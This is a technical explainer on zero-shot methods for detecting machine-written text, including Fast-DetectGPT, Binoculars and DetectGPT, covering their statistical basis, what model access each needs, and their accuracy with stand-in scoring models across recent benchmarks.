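In an invented example, a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 at every position. The mean log-probability at one position is −1.21 and the variance is 0.33. For a passage of 100 tokens, $\mu$ is −121.3 and $\sigma$ is 5.75. A passage with a log-probability of −104 scores 3.0, and one with −121 scores about 0.05. Bao and colleagues report similar typical values, about 3 for machine text and 0 for human text.

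### Why one pass is enough, and what it costs in access

A language model can process an existing passage in a single run, called a *forward pass*, which produces the next-token distribution at every position. Fast-DetectGPT's alternatives all use the original context, so those distributions contain every probability it needs, and it takes one pass instead of DetectGPT's 101.

Bao and colleagues first estimated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by drawing 10,000 random alternatives from these distributions. They then found that the exact sums gave almost the same accuracy and were about 10% faster. Random draws require the same access as the exact sums, because a draw can produce any token and the tester has to know that token's probability.

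Fast-DetectGPT needs more from the model than DetectGPT does. Scoring access provides $\log p(x)$, but $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the whole distribution at every position. A tester with scoring access could in principle get each missing probability by submitting the text up to that position followed by one candidate token, but this would take about ten million submissions for a 200-token passage and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

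The test doesn't need the model's parameters, though, or even the names of the alternative tokens. Bao and colleagues explain in their Glimpse paper that the mean and variance depend only on the probability values, so an unlabelled list of them is enough. Glimpse can therefore estimate the values that a service leaves out without identifying the tokens they belong to.

### Accuracy and speed with the same model

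When each of the five original open models scored its own text, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.9887, compared with 0.9554 for DetectGPT. Bao and colleagues call this a relative improvement of about 75%, because it closed about three quarters of the gap between DetectGPT and a perfect score of 1.0. The gain was largest on the text where DetectGPT scored lowest. The AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.96 on Wikipedia paragraphs by GPT-NeoX, and from 0.55 to 0.88 on those by the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2. DetectGPT scored slightly higher on news by GPT-Neo, at 0.991 against 0.989.

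Fast-DetectGPT processed the same news articles about 340 times faster than DetectGPT, taking 233 seconds instead of 22 hours on the same kind of chip.

Bao and colleagues also found that the score is related to two older tests, log-likelihood and entropy. The quantity $-\mu$ is the sum of the entropies at all positions, so the score's numerator, $\log p(x) - \mu$, is the passage's log-likelihood plus its entropy. In the same experiment, log-likelihood alone had an average AUROC of 0.87, and entropy alone had 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

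Entropy is useful in the combination because it provides a baseline for each token. A log-probability of −3 is unremarkable where many words could follow, but surprising where the model gave another word almost all the probability. Adding the entropy corrects for this difference. On news articles by ChatGPT, the correction reduced the standard deviation of the log-probabilities across tokens from 2.19 to 1.63. It also helps with the capybara problem, since a strange subject tends to raise the entropy as well as make the actual words less likely.

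The score is accurate, but the theory behind it is less settled. If a model draws tokens with exactly the probabilities it assigns, each token comes from the same distribution as the alternatives, so the numerator should average zero. A typical machine score of 3 must therefore have another cause, such as a generator that favours likely tokens or a second model that supplies the alternatives. Lowering the generation temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.989 to 0.9995, which fits the first explanation. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) justifies the statistic by the consistent observation that it is larger for machine text.

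### Binoculars

Fast-DetectGPT can also take its alternatives from a second model, $q$, while the first model, $p$, scores them. The mean then becomes

$$\mu = \sum_j \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p(v \mid x_{<j})$$

Its negative is the *cross-entropy* of the two models, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. Binoculars uses the same quantity but divides by it instead of subtracting it:

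$$B(x) = \frac{\sum_j \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_j \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p(v \mid x_{<j})}$$

Hans and colleagues describe this as the ratio of perplexity to *cross-perplexity*, although strictly it is a ratio of their logarithms. In their standard version, $p$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model trained to follow instructions, and $q$ is Falcon-7B, the model it was made from. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) likewise treats Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars as two ways of comparing how surprising a token is with the cross-entropy of two models.

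The numerator measures how surprising the passage is to $p$, and the denominator how surprising $q$'s predictions would be in the same places. Human text will have the higher ratio if the predictions of two similar language models match each other more closely than a human's writing matches either. For the capybara passage, the logarithm of the perplexity was 2.20, which is above the average for human text, but the logarithm of the cross-perplexity was also high, at about 3.0. Their ratio, 0.73, was well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified the passage as machine-written, while DetectGPT classified it as human.

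The ratio works much better than either of its parts alone. Hans and colleagues tested all three on news articles written by ChatGPT, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The ratio detected 95% of the articles, perplexity alone 65%, and cross-perplexity alone 4%.

The ratio doesn't solve the problem of famous texts. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range. Binoculars wrongly flagged three of the 11 well-known texts that Hans and colleagues tried.

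Cross-perplexity requires the full distributions of both models, because every term multiplies $q$'s probability for a token by $p$'s log-probability for the same token. The two models must therefore share a *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into tokens. If one model split "doesn't" into "doesn" and "'t" and the other into "does" and "n't", they would predict different tokens at different positions, and their probabilities could not be matched and multiplied.

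A tester can easily get two models with a shared tokenizer by pairing a model with its instruction-trained version. *SPADE* (2026) runs both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with such pairs from the Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Neither model has to be the generator, so a tester can use two open models and get full access to both, though using stand-ins for the generator may reduce accuracy.

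### How access depends on the comparison

Tests that judge a token against its alternatives need more than the token's own probability. Newer tests follow the same pattern. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) describes Lastde, which treats the probabilities of a passage's tokens as a series over time and combines a measure of its fluctuations with the overall likelihood. Scoring access is enough for that, because the series contains no alternatives. NTS, another recent test that *SPADE* includes, compares a text's scores at a high and a low temperature. Calculating a token's probability at a new temperature $T$ requires the full distribution:

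$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

The denominator includes every token $u$ in the vocabulary, even though NTS needs the result only for the tokens in the text.

DetectGPT also uses alternatives, but T5 writes them and the generator scores each one as a complete text. This requires less access to the generator but about 100 extra scorings. Descriptions of the field often miss this distinction. *Variation is the Key* (2026), for example, describes white-box methods as having access to the model's confidence in every possible next token, and lists DetectGPT among them.

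| Test | Least access that suffices | Passes through the scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability or perplexity | Scoring access | 1 |
| Lastde | Scoring access | 1 |
| DetectGPT | Scoring access | About 101 |
| Rank or log-rank | Each token's rank, normally from the full distribution | 1 |
| LRR | Each token's rank and log-probability | 1 |
| NPR | Each token's rank, in the passage and in every rewrite | 51 with 50 rewrites |
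| Entropy | Full next-token distribution | 1 |
| NTS | Full next-token distribution | 1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Full next-token distribution | 1 |
| Binoculars | Full next-token distributions from two models with the same tokenizer | 1 for each model |

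## Why does a test lose power when the wrong model does the scoring?

A zero-shot test works best when the scoring model gives each token the probability with which the generator chose it. Under any other scoring model, the generator's text looks less predictable on average, and human text may look more predictable. Both effects shrink the difference that the test relies on. Statistical theory gives the size of this loss and shows that the generator's probabilities are only one of the two quantities an ideal test would use.

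### The ideal test needs two probabilities

Suppose a passage $x$ came either from a known generator, which produces it with probability $p_A(x)$, or from a known human source, which produces it with probability $p_H(x)$. The best score for telling them apart is the *log-likelihood ratio*:

$$s(x) = \log p_A(x) - \log p_H(x)$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate catches more machine texts than one that flags passages with a high ratio of probability under the generator to probability under the human source. The generator's probability alone isn't enough to classify a passage. For example, a log-probability of −200 under the generator is evidence of machine writing if the human source gives the passage −230, but of human writing if the human source gives it −180.

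Even the ideal test makes mistakes if both sources can produce the same text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) expresses this limit using the *total variation distance*, which is 0 when two sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text. At a distance of 0.1, no detector can reach an AUROC above about 0.6 from a single sample. More samples help, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance requires about four times as many. The option of using more samples is therefore more useful to someone checking hundreds of posts from one social media account than to a teacher with one essay.

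We can compute $p_A(x)$ from the generator, but not $p_H(x)$, because people don't write from a single distribution. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the examples of a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing carefully in a second language.

A detector that leaves out $p_H$ can mistake plain human writing for machine text. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the false positive rate fell to 12%, so help from a machine made the essays look more human. A test with the right $p_H$ would have accounted for these writers also using plain, predictable phrases. Another group achieved something close to this in a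 narrow setting. It built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and reported near-perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native writers. But the group had human essays from the same exam to learn from, which a zero-shot detector does not.

### Substitutes for the human half

Several zero-shot tests have the same form as the log-likelihood ratio, with a computable quantity in place of $\log p_H(x)$. This is an interpretation, not a proof, and the tests' inventors mostly justify them in other ways.

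DetectGPT subtracts the mean log-probability of the rewrites from the log-probability of the original passage. The mean is a substitute for the log-probability of a person writing the passage. A person with the same thing to say would probably have worded it differently, and the rewrites are a sample of different wordings. Their mean falls for difficult subjects and rises for easy ones, as a human probability would. The substitute's weakness is that T5 chooses the wordings and the generator scores them, so neither step involves a person.

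The entropy in Fast-DetectGPT and the cross-perplexity in Binoculars can both be read as estimates of how hard each position is to predict for a writer other than the suspected one.

Entropy can also be read as a forecast of how the generator's own text should score. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the log-perplexity of a long text under the model that generated it converges to the average entropy of that model's next-token distributions. The test then checks whether a passage's log-perplexity is close to that average. The two readings disagree about a passage that is much more predictable than its entropy implies. Such a passage is strong evidence of a machine if entropy replaces the human half, but if entropy is a forecast, the passage doesn't fit the generator, at least not at its standard settings.

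The most direct substitute for the human source is a model trained to imitate human writing. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores a text by its log-probability under an instruction-trained model minus its log-probability under the base model it was made from. The paper derives this score from the theory of training on human preferences, but it also resembles the ideal ratio, with the base model standing in for the human source. On a benchmark of texts from four other generators, including GPT-3.5 and Claude, the method averaged 91.8 across AUROC and a related accuracy measure with a pair of one-billion-parameter Llama models. Log-probability under the instruction-trained model alone averaged 77.5, and Binoculars averaged 87.7. With a pair of Gemma models, the new method averaged only 77.1, slightly below Binoculars,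 so its accuracy depends heavily on which pair is used.

*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) describes a detector that compares a text with reference collections of human and machine writing. The detector sorts tokens into a few levels of surprise and counts how often the text moves from one level to another. Machine text, for instance, tends to return to a very predictable token straight after a surprising one. The detector then measures whether the counts are closer to those of the human or the machine collection. Under simplifying assumptions, the result equals a log-likelihood ratio. The method requires labelled texts for both collections.

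### The cost of a mismatch

Now suppose that generator A wrote the text and stand-in B scores it. At any position, the expected negative log-probability is

$$-\sum_v A(v)\log B(v) = \underbrace{-\sum_v A(v)\log A(v)}_{H(A)} + \underbrace{\sum_v A(v)\log\frac{A(v)}{B(v)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)}$$

The first term is A's entropy, the average negative log-probability that A assigns to its own text. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from A to B, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So a stand-in whose distribution differs from A's will, on average, assign A's text a lower log-probability than A does.

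An invented example shows what this does to a test. Suppose that every position in a text has the same three possible words, chosen independently:

| Word | Generator A | Stand-in B | Human writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| large | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| huge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The generator uses "big" more often than the human does. When A scores the text, its own text has an average negative log-probability of 0.80 *nats* per word (the unit for natural logarithms) and human text has 1.28, a gap of 0.48. When B scores the text, the average for machine text rises by the divergence, 0.21, to 1.01. The average for human text falls to 1.18, because B gives "large" a higher probability than A does and the human uses it often. The gap shrinks to 0.17.

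The smaller the gap, the more text the tester needs. The random variation in an average over $N$ words shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the number of words needed for a given separation grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the scores vary equally from word to word under both models, the tester needs $(0.48/0.174)^2$, or about 7.6, times as many words with B as with A. If 100 words are enough with A, the tester needs about 760 with B. In this example B's scores vary less than A's, which reduces the factor to about 4.

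Other stand-ins can do worse. Models C and D below are also invented, with probabilities for "big", "large" and "huge" in that order:

| Scoring model | Machine text | Human text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| B (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.01 | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| C (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0 |
| D (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 1.39 | 1.22 | −0.16 |

No amount of text helps a test based on average log-probability under C, and under D more text makes the test more likely to give the wrong answer, because human writing scores as more predictable than the machine's.

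Writing $H$ for the human distribution and $H(\cdot)$ for entropy, the gap under any stand-in is

$$H(H) - H(A) + \mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,B) - \mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)$$

Only the last two terms depend on the stand-in. They reduce the gap whenever B is closer to human writing than to the generator's, as in the example (0.10 against 0.21). A stand-in can therefore model human prose very well and still be a poor scoring model for this test.

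Real tokens depend on the words before them, so the mismatch varies by position, but the same equation holds at each position given the preceding text. Tests that subtract entropy or divide by cross-perplexity remove some variation between easy and hard passages. They still score A's text with B's probabilities, so the mismatch remains.

### What researchers have proved for texts of limited length

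These calculations describe averages, but a tester has one text of limited length. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) relates the ideal test's error to the KL divergence between human writing and the generator. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine texts that the test misses shrinks roughly as $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over $n$ independent tokens, so it shrinks more slowly when the generator is closer to human writing.

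*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) proves results for finite texts in which each token may depend on all the earlier ones. Its test attributes a text to model A if the text's average negative log-probability under A is within a tolerance $t$ of A's average entropy over the same text. When A wrote the text, the difference between each token's negative log-probability and its expected value averages zero, whatever came before. The running sum of these differences is a martingale, and *concentration inequalities* limit how far it is likely to drift from zero. As a result, the probabilities of wrongly attributing a text to A and of missing one that A wrote both fall exponentially with length.

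The proof requires the tester to know A's full next-token distributions given the prompt. For its limit on false accusations, the main version also assumes that each token's probability is either zero or at least some small floor, and that every other possible author differs from A by a minimum amount. That last condition is hard to check for an unknown author, and a different style is not always enough to meet it. In the three-word example, a writer who used "big" 75% of the time, "large" 6% and "huge" 19% would have the same average score under A as A itself, so the test could not tell them apart however long the text was.

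The guarantees are also loose. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a tolerance of 0.24 nats, half the gap in the example, a text needs about 700,000 tokens before the formula guarantees that the test misses at most 1% of machine texts. In experiments, Radvand and colleagues found that performance usually stabilised after 30 to 150 tokens. They tested three open models on news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. When each model scored its own text, AUROCs were between 0.97 and 1.00. But at a false positive rate of at most 1%, the test caught only 72% of the Wikipedia-style paragraphs written by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

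They also prove that, for independent tokens, the false positive rate and the miss rate of any test must add up to at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}}$. In the three-word example, the divergence from the human writer to A is 0.20 per word, so after ten words the two rates add up to at least 7%, even if both sources' probabilities are known exactly.

### When the generator's own probabilities don't match

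Even with the right model, a tester may not get the right probabilities. The generator produced the text from a particular prompt and under particular settings, and someone may have edited it since. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) suggest in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* that anything that stops a tester from reproducing the original likelihoods could reduce accuracy.

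Without the prompt $c$, a tester computes $p(x)$, but the generator wrote from $p(x \mid c)$. These distributions diverge, so even the right model is in effect a wrong one. Commercial chatbots usually also have a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the operator that users may never see.

Taguchi and colleagues measured the effect on news summaries written by the chat version of Llama 2, with human-written texts from a news dataset for comparison. GPT-2 XL, the scoring model in most of the tests, scored each machine summary once on its own and once with the prompt as context. The prompt included the news article but did not count towards the score.

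| Test | AUROC without the prompt | AUROC with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.47 | 0.998 |
| DetectGPT, 5 rewrites | 0.45 | 1.000 |
| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Binoculars | 0.88 | 0.999 |

The second column almost certainly overstates the benefit of supplying the prompt. The researchers supplied it only for the machine texts and gave the human texts no context. Any summary is easier to predict after the article it summarises, even one a person wrote, so part of the difference comes from the article and not from the author. A real tester also wouldn't know which texts to supply a prompt for. The first column, scored without the prompt, is more informative. There, average log-probability and DetectGPT did no better than guessing, while the two tests that adjust for how predictable each position is did much better. But the missing prompt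 can't explain all of the lost power, because the scoring model was a stand-in and DetectGPT had only five rewrites.

Even a generic prompt can change detection accuracy. Glimpse (Bao et al.) tested different handwritten instructions placed before the texts being scored. With GPT-4 as the scoring model, accuracy ranged from 0.73 with no instructions to 0.97 with the best ones. GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and two base models changed less. One plausible explanation is that a chat model learns to write replies inside a conversation, so its probabilities for a text without a prompt differ from those it normally writes with.

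A service's sampling settings change how likely the generator is to pick each word. In the three-word example, lowering A's temperature to 0.5 raises its use of "big" from 70% to 91%, and the gap under A's standard probabilities grows from 0.48 to 0.80. Raising the temperature to 2 cuts the gap to 0.19.

Moderate sampling settings often make machine-written text easier to detect. In their Fast-DetectGPT paper, Bao and colleagues report that plain log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.98 when five open models wrote at a temperature of 0.8, compared with 0.87 in their main experiment. When the models drew only from their 40 most likely tokens, the AUROC was 0.89.

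Other settings reverse the gap. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* compares 37 settings of one small Llama model. Human texts had an average perplexity of 14. The model's texts averaged 4 at a temperature of 0.7, 11 at 0.9, 38 at 1.0 and 612 at 1.1. A mild penalty for repeating words, which many services offer, raised the figure to 108. Some detectors' AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.01 as the settings changed. At 0.01, a detector ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order, as stand-in D does in the example.

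A tester who knew the generator's sampling settings could correct for them. For instance, if the generator picked only from its 40 most likely tokens, a single token from outside that list in an unedited text would rule that generator out. But the correction also requires the prompt and the full distribution, or at least the token ranks, and a person checking a finished essay rarely knows the settings.

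Companies update their models, sometimes under the same public name, and each update can change the probabilities a model assigns to text. *DALD* shows that when Fast-DetectGPT keeps the same stand-in model, its accuracy falls unevenly across successive versions of OpenAI's models, with a sharp drop for a GPT-3.5 release from November 2023. A tester who once had access to the generator and kept an old copy would have the same problem.

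**Editing.** When a person rewrites a sentence, its words no longer come from the generator. Radvand and colleagues ran their test on a public benchmark of about six million machine texts, using a small Falcon model to do the scoring. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test caught 83% of unedited machine texts but only 49% after a program had swapped words for synonyms. The detection rate of Binoculars fell from 80% to 44%. Paraphrasing lowered detection much less, probably because another language model did the paraphrasing and its wording was also predictable.

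### "Did this model write it?" and "did any machine write it?"

Mitchell and colleagues define DetectGPT's task as deciding whether a passage is a sample from one particular source model, but a teacher usually wants to know whether a student used any model. A low score under model A is evidence that A didn't generate the passage. The passage could still have come from a human or another model, so a student who used a different chatbot could go undetected.

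The ideal test for any machine would put all the generators into the ratio:

$$\log \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)}{p_H(x)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the text's probability under generator $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of machine texts that come from that generator. The sum would have to cover every model in use, in each version and with each plausible prompt and setting. If it left out even one generator with a distinctive style, the test would miss that generator's texts.

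If the possible generators form a short, known list, a tester can compare them directly. Radvand and colleagues did this with four open models by checking which one gave a 300-token text the lowest perplexity. The method wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to the model under test. It usually missed no more than 4% of a model's own texts, but for Llama 3 it missed 14% of news articles and 10% of Wikipedia-style paragraphs. The list also included Llama 2, and models from the same family are harder to tell apart. In theory, a longer list requires only slightly more text, since the extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of models. But the method is only valid if one of the listed models wrote the text, because it would attribute even a human essay to one of them.

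Scoring with a stand-in model instead assumes that language models resemble one another more than they resemble people, which Radvand and colleagues describe as a working hypothesis. Where that holds, one stand-in can detect text from generators the tester has never had access to. Its score can then suggest that a machine wrote the passage, but not which one.

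## How accurate are zero-shot tests when a stand-in model does the scoring?

When a stand-in model scores text from recent generators, the accuracy of zero-shot tests ranges from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. Accuracy depends on the kind of text, the generator and the instructions it received. Someone checking an essay rarely knows the generator or its instructions.

### Results on recent generators

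Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on three collections of English text. They scored every text with Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, the standard pair for Binoculars. Neither model had written any of the texts. On HART, a collection that includes text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both tests had an AUROC of 0.91. On the benchmark *DetectRL-X* (2026), which has text from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, the figures were 0.69 and 0.68. On GEN, a collection of text from eight open models, both tests did slightly worse than chance.

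*DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) introduced a larger benchmark, MIRAGE, with 13 commercial generators and four open ones. The commercial models include o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that work through a problem before they answer. Each generator received the first 30 tokens of a human text and wrote an article of about 150 words in a randomly chosen style, such as "journalistic" or "poetic". The detectors scored the text with GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021 with 2.7 billion parameters. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.78, DetectGPT 0.64 and plain log-probability 0.49.

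*SPADE* adds results on two more collections, EvoBench and part of RAID, with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the stand-in. The table gives each collection's AUROC and, in brackets, the share of machine texts that the test caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Collection | Generators | Stand-in | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Falcon-7B pair | 0.91 (84%) | 0.91 (86%) |
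| MIRAGE | 17, including GPT-4o and o3-mini | GPT-Neo, with GPT-J | 0.78 (43%) | Not tested |
| EvoBench | Six model families | Qwen3-8B pair | 0.74 (30%) | 0.73 (33%) |
| DetectRL-X | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max | Falcon-7B pair | 0.69 (16%) | 0.68 (9%) |
| RAID (part) | Seven instruction-trained models | Qwen3-8B pair | 0.67 (25%) | 0.72 (37%) |
| GEN | Eight open models | Falcon-7B pair | 0.47 (27%) | 0.46 (24%) |

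Suppose a school runs Binoculars on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. At the DetectRL-X rates, the test would flag 9 of the machine-written essays and wrongly flag 45 that students wrote themselves. At the HART rates, it would flag 86 of the machine-written essays and still wrongly flag 45 others. The school could not tell which rates applied to its own essays.

DetectGPT did worse than these averages suggest. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught under 3% of the machine texts in MIRAGE, less than the 5% that random flagging would catch. On GPT-4o's articles, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.63, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.84 and caught 40% of the articles.

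The newest closed generator in these tests is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Companies have since released several generations of models, and the detectors could be more or less accurate on text from those.

### Why the results vary so much

Part of the variation comes from the generators. Two of the eight in GEN are GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, open reasoning models that OpenAI released together. With the Falcon pair as the stand-in, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.86 for the larger model's text and 0.26 for the smaller one's. Plain log-probability had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.03, because nearly all of the smaller model's texts were less predictable under Falcon than human writing was. Fast-DetectGPT could catch 27% of the machine texts in GEN despite an overall AUROC below 0.5 because it worked well on a few generators, while on others it tended to score human writing as more machine-like than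 the generator's text.

How a generator's texts were produced can matter just as much. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that runs many detectors on many datasets, reports AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-4o text. On two datasets of stories based on the same collection of Reddit writing prompts, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.99. The generator and the type of text were the same, so the difference probably comes from the instructions, the length of the stories or the sampling settings.

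Longer texts help only if the test already separates human from machine writing. Tang and colleagues took texts of at least 256 tokens and scored the first 64, 128 and 256 tokens of each. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.88 at 64 tokens to 0.96 at 256 on HART, but fell from 0.61 to 0.54 on GEN. The theory of mismatch predicts such a fall when human text is more predictable to the stand-in than machine text.

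When one stand-in gives poor results, switching to another often changes little. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) ran Fast-DetectGPT with five scoring models. The AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.68 on text from Claude 3.5 Haiku and between 0.57 and 0.62 on text from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake messages about disasters, compared stand-ins from five model families. AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.52 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.42 to 0.49 for Binoculars. Stand-ins from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the lowest AUROCs, even though a Qwen model had written the fake messages. A stand-in from the same family is still a different model, and it scores the text without the prompt.

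### Results at low false positive rates

A test with a higher AUROC can catch fewer machine texts at a strict threshold. On the part of RAID that *SPADE* used, plain log-probability had the highest AUROC of the zero-shot tests, 0.78, but caught only 8% of the machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%. Binoculars had a lower AUROC, 0.72, but caught 37% at the same false positive rate.

This is likely because some human texts are very predictable. A threshold that avoids flagging them also misses most machine texts, even if machine texts are more predictable on average. Binoculars adjusts for how predictable each position is, which moves the scores of some of those human texts away from the machine range.

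RAID covers eight kinds of writing, and Binoculars did much better on some than on others:

| Kind of text | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.81 | 51% |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.76 | 44% |
| Books | 0.75 | 41% |
| News | 0.76 | 39% |
| Reddit posts | 0.77 | 36% |
| Reviews | 0.72 | 35% |
| Poetry | 0.65 | 27% |
| Recipes | 0.54 | 24% |

Recipes follow a fixed form whoever writes them, which may be why they are so hard to classify.

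These results are far below those in the paper that introduced Binoculars, where the test detected 95% of news articles written by ChatGPT at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The gap may come partly from RAID's wider range of generators and texts, and from using Qwen3 instead of Falcon as the stand-in. Newer generators can't explain all of it, because RAID appeared in 2024, the same year as Binoculars.

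On EvoBench, plain log-probability caught 49% of the machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 33% and 30%. Most of its lead came from biomedical and creative writing. On a set of short texts about harmful subjects, no zero-shot test had an AUROC above 0.57 or caught more than 9% of the machine texts.

The early figures for Fast-DetectGPT at low false positive rates should also be treated with caution. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%, but Bao and colleagues used only 150 texts from each generator for each kind of writing. If there were also 150 human stories, a 1% rate allows only one false accusation, and a single unusual human story could have changed the 87% considerably. Fast-DetectGPT caught 89% of GPT-4's stories at a false positive rate just under 10%.

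### The first experiments with stand-ins

In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues tested how well DetectGPT works when the scoring model is not the generator. They had three open models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, each score text from all three, covering news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. DetectGPT's AUROC was higher when a model scored its own text than when another model scored it. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the method is best suited to cases where the tester can query the generator. They also found that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better stand-ins on average than GPT-J, the largest of the three, and suggested combining several scoring models.

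Bao and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they introduced Fast-DetectGPT. GPT-Neo scored text from five open models, and GPT-J supplied Fast-DetectGPT's alternative tokens. They chose GPT-Neo because it did better as a stand-in than GPT-2 or GPT-J.

Their published averages make the loss from using a stand-in look smaller than it was, because GPT-Neo is also one of the five generators. In that column GPT-Neo scored its own text. The table shows the averages with and without it:

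| Test | Five generators: own scores | Five generators: GPT-Neo scores | Without GPT-Neo's text: own scores | Without GPT-Neo's text: GPT-Neo scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.847 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.960 |

Scoring with a stand-in model instead of the generator roughly triples the errors of both DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT. The share of pairs of human and machine texts ranked in the wrong order rises from 5% to 15% for DetectGPT and from 1.3% to 4.0% for Fast-DetectGPT. The increase is smaller for Fast-DetectGPT, at 2.7 percentage points against 10.2, because it made fewer errors with the generator's own scores.

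This was also an easy test for a stand-in because EleutherAI developed GPT-Neo and two of the other generators, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and trained all three on the same collection of text. Commercial models differ more from GPT-Neo. They are also trained to follow instructions, which changes how they write.

The same paper has results for two commercial generators, again with GPT-Neo as the stand-in. Fu and colleagues used GPT-Neo for MIRAGE two years later, so the three sets of results can stand side by side:

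| Test, with GPT-Neo scoring | ChatGPT (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) | MIRAGE's 17 generators (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-probability | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

DetectGPT beat plain log-probability when open models scored their own text, but it did worse on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Without the generator's probabilities, using a hundred rewrites of each passage gave worse results than averaging the log-probabilities of the original. On GPT-4's news articles, DetectGPT's AUROC was only 0.57. On GPT-4's stories, its accuracy rose with length at first but fell once the passages had more than about 90 words, while Fast-DetectGPT's kept rising.

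By 2025 the accuracy of plain log-probability had dropped to chance. Newer generators probably account for some of the decline, since an old stand-in assigns lower probabilities to text from better models. The texts also differ, as Bao and colleagues used news, stories and biomedical answers, while MIRAGE also includes emails, product reviews and patents. MIRAGE's instructions also specify a style, and a request for a "poetic" article is likely to produce words to which GPT-Neo gives a low probability.

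### Are smaller models better stand-ins?

In the most extensive experiment with DetectGPT, smaller models were better stand-ins than larger ones. The largest open model available may therefore not be the best stand-in for a large commercial model, even though one might expect it to be the most similar.

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used 23 models with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters to score text from 15 generators. They gave each generator the first 20 tokens of each of 300 human texts and let it write a continuation. They then applied DetectGPT's procedure to Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, using T5 to produce the rewrites.

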